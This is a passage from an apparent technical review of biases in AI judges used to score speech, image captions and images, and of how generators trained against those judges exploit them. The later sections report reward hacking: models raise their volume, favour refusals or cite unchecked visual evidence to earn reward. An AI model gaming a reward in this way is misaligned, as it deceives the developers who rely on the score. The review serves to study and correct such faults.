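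The fuller sentences came from a text simplification dataset. One simplified sentence says that Perth is used for other settlements worldwide, while the original takes more than twice as many words. Length alone did not explain the judges' preference for the originals, since padding and repetition did not help. When Huo and colleagues padded the shorter sentence to the same duration, the fuller one still won 70 percent of the time. Judges differed greatly. The preference was 0.85 for UniSRM but 0.57 for SpeechJudge's generative judge, close to the listeners' 0.55. Telling Gemini 3.1 Pro to disregard position and length hardly changed its preference, from 0.701 to 0.695.

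The same speakers recorded the same sentences in different moods. Listeners disliked sad delivery even more than the judges did, so penalising sadness does not show that a judge is faulty. The judges' scoring of happy delivery is a clearer problem, because three of the five favoured it and listeners on average did not.

Scoring one clip at a time often hid these effects. When Huo and colleagues added a second of silence to each end of a clip, UniSRM's scores barely changed, but the padded clip won only 7 percent of direct comparisons. A judge that passes the fourth check when scoring single clips may still fail it when comparing them.

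Reading the judge's reasons would not have revealed the problem. In the loudness test, UniSRM's rationales never used words such as "loud" or "volume", though they always mentioned naturalness, prosody or quality. Across the judges, at most 3 percent of the rationales about fuller sentences mentioned length. Four judges mentioned repetition more often, in 6 to 28 percent of cases. SpeechJudge's generative judge did describe one sad clip as flat and slow, but it treated the mood as a defect, calling the clip robotic and scoring it 2, against 9 for the neutral version. Training SpeechCritic on written reasons likewise made it no more accurate.

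The human part of this audit was small, with 60 pairs and 449 valid judgements. It would cost about $200 at the rate for Broukhim and colleagues' listeners, which was 45 cents per judgement. A sample of this size is enough to detect a mismatch as large as the one for fuller sentences, but not to measure small ones.

### Reversing the order and removing hints

Reversing the order of two clips can expose a judge that makes little use of the audio. In *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation*, Park, Chan and colleagues (2026) presented six models with pairs of clips in both orders. When they joined the clips into one recording, Qwen3-Omni-Thinking always chose the same position in both orders, on every task. Audio-Flamingo-3 did the same when choosing between clean and noisy speech, but it correctly picked an angry voice over a neutral one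 95 percent of the time. The result on one easy task is therefore not enough to establish whether a judge uses the audio.

The results also depend on whether the clips are joined into one file or sent separately. With joined clips, Gemini 3 Flash correctly identified which of two clips came from a given speaker 88 percent of the time. With separate files, it chose the same position in every trial and scored 50 percent. Separate files reduced GPT-Audio's position bias on noisy speech, but the model then chose the clean clip only 39 percent of the time. A developer therefore needs to run the check in the same format that the finished system will use.

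Judges may also rely on text in the prompt instead of listening. Some speech judges receive a written description of the recording, which may include a label from an emotion classifier. In Park, Chan and colleagues' test with eight emotions, the classifier was right 80 percent of the time. Five of the six judges scored exactly 80 percent when they received its labels without the sound. With descriptions of pitch and other features but no label, the judges scored 13 to 19 percent, where guessing would give 12.5, so they had evidently copied the label. When the label was deliberately wrong, five judges scored 10 percent or less, even when they also had the recording.

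Wrong labels for the spoken language did far less harm, and four judges still named the right language at least 97 percent of the time. Park, Chan and colleagues conclude that judges copy a label when they cannot infer the answer from the sound. But the written description included a transcript, which may have exposed the wrong label. Five judges could name the language almost perfectly from the text alone.

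Another of their tests further weakens the explanation. They gave judges recordings with grading hints that named the wrong language. Audio-Flamingo-3 repeated the wrong language 89 percent of the time, although it identified 99 percent of the languages correctly from sound alone. Evidently, a judge that can hear the answer won't necessarily use it. The simplest protection is to leave out of the prompt anything that states the answer.

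### Favouring particular models

A judge can pass every check on its use of the input and still favour certain models' writing, as Koyama and colleagues found with image captions. They suggest that a model gives high scores to text it would have been likely to generate itself.

Showing the judge human-written captions for comparison did not reliably reduce self-preference. On the study's scale, where 0 means no self-preference, it lowered GPT-4o's figure from 1.08 to 0.55 but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 1.84 to 2.64. The combination of five judges did better, with a figure of only 0.18 for Gemini's captions, though Gemini was not one of the five. It also marked down captions from LLaVA-OneVision, which was one of the five, by 0.90, so combining judges can introduce a bias in the other direction. The study covers only captions, and the size of the effect may differ on other tasks.

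### When the judge becomes the reward

At the rate in the loudness test, a speech generator trained with such a judge could win about 58 percent of comparisons with an earlier version of itself just by raising its volume by 6 decibels. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar shortcut in models that take pictures as input, where training reinforces phrasing that earns a high reward and the model doesn't use the picture.

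Asonitis and colleagues measured the effect in speech by using reinforcement learning to raise a single automatic quality score. The score climbed towards its maximum while independent judges and human listeners rated the speech as worse. Training on an equally weighted combination of several scores was less prone to this and tended to improve the generator. The scores came from small speech-quality predictors, so the experiment does not show how fast a generator would exploit a large audio-language judge.

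In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones, then had a much larger model grade the results. When the reward depended only on the form of the response and favoured refusals, 42.6 percent of the smallest model's responses exploited it. Adding a comparison with keywords from a reference answer lowered this to 25.5 percent.

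Yao and colleagues then added points for citing visual evidence, but checked the evidence only by keywords. Exploitation rose slightly, to 27.7 percent, and on ambiguous questions it rose from 30.6 to 36.7 percent. The model could earn the extra points by naming things without checking that the picture contained them, much as an answer can score well with a judge that has informativeness bias. On a separate task with charts, a vision-language judge that compared the evidence with the picture reduced exploitation. The final grading relied on a model from the same family, so it may have missed some shared blind spots.

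Image generators also exploit their rewards. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* reports that some reward models encouraged unrequested, garbled text. Adding a reward that checks each picture for such text can discourage it. A gradual drift, for example towards photographic realism, is harder to detect in a single picture, so the method compares each new picture with one the generator made from the same prompt before post-training.

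### Which faults more preference data would cure

More pairs of the usual kind are unlikely to remove informativeness bias. If people prefer the fuller answer in about two thirds of the pairs, a judge trained on them can keep using fullness as a shortcut. Pairs in which the fuller answer is wrong would be more useful. Machines can produce many of these by altering facts, and the 3,000 altered sets greatly reduced the tendency to follow the text. If the judge cannot make out a detail at all, it probably needs a better image encoder or a sharper picture.

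For speech, human labels could help correct a judge's preference when listeners don't share it. Listeners do share the preference for louder clips, so human labels on recordings of unequal volume would teach the judge to reward loudness. Developers should equalise the volume before people label the clips and again before the judge scores them. Listeners did not share the judges' strong preference for fuller sentences or some judges' preference for happy delivery, so new human comparisons of such pairs could help correct both.

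Order effects and copied hints come largely from how a developer presents the material. Judging each pair in both orders limits order effects, and deleting the hints removes the copying, so neither fix needs new labels. Human data matters most for favouritism towards particular models, because when the judge disagrees with other models, their scores cannot establish which is right. The human ratings should cover outputs from many generators, including models related to the judge.
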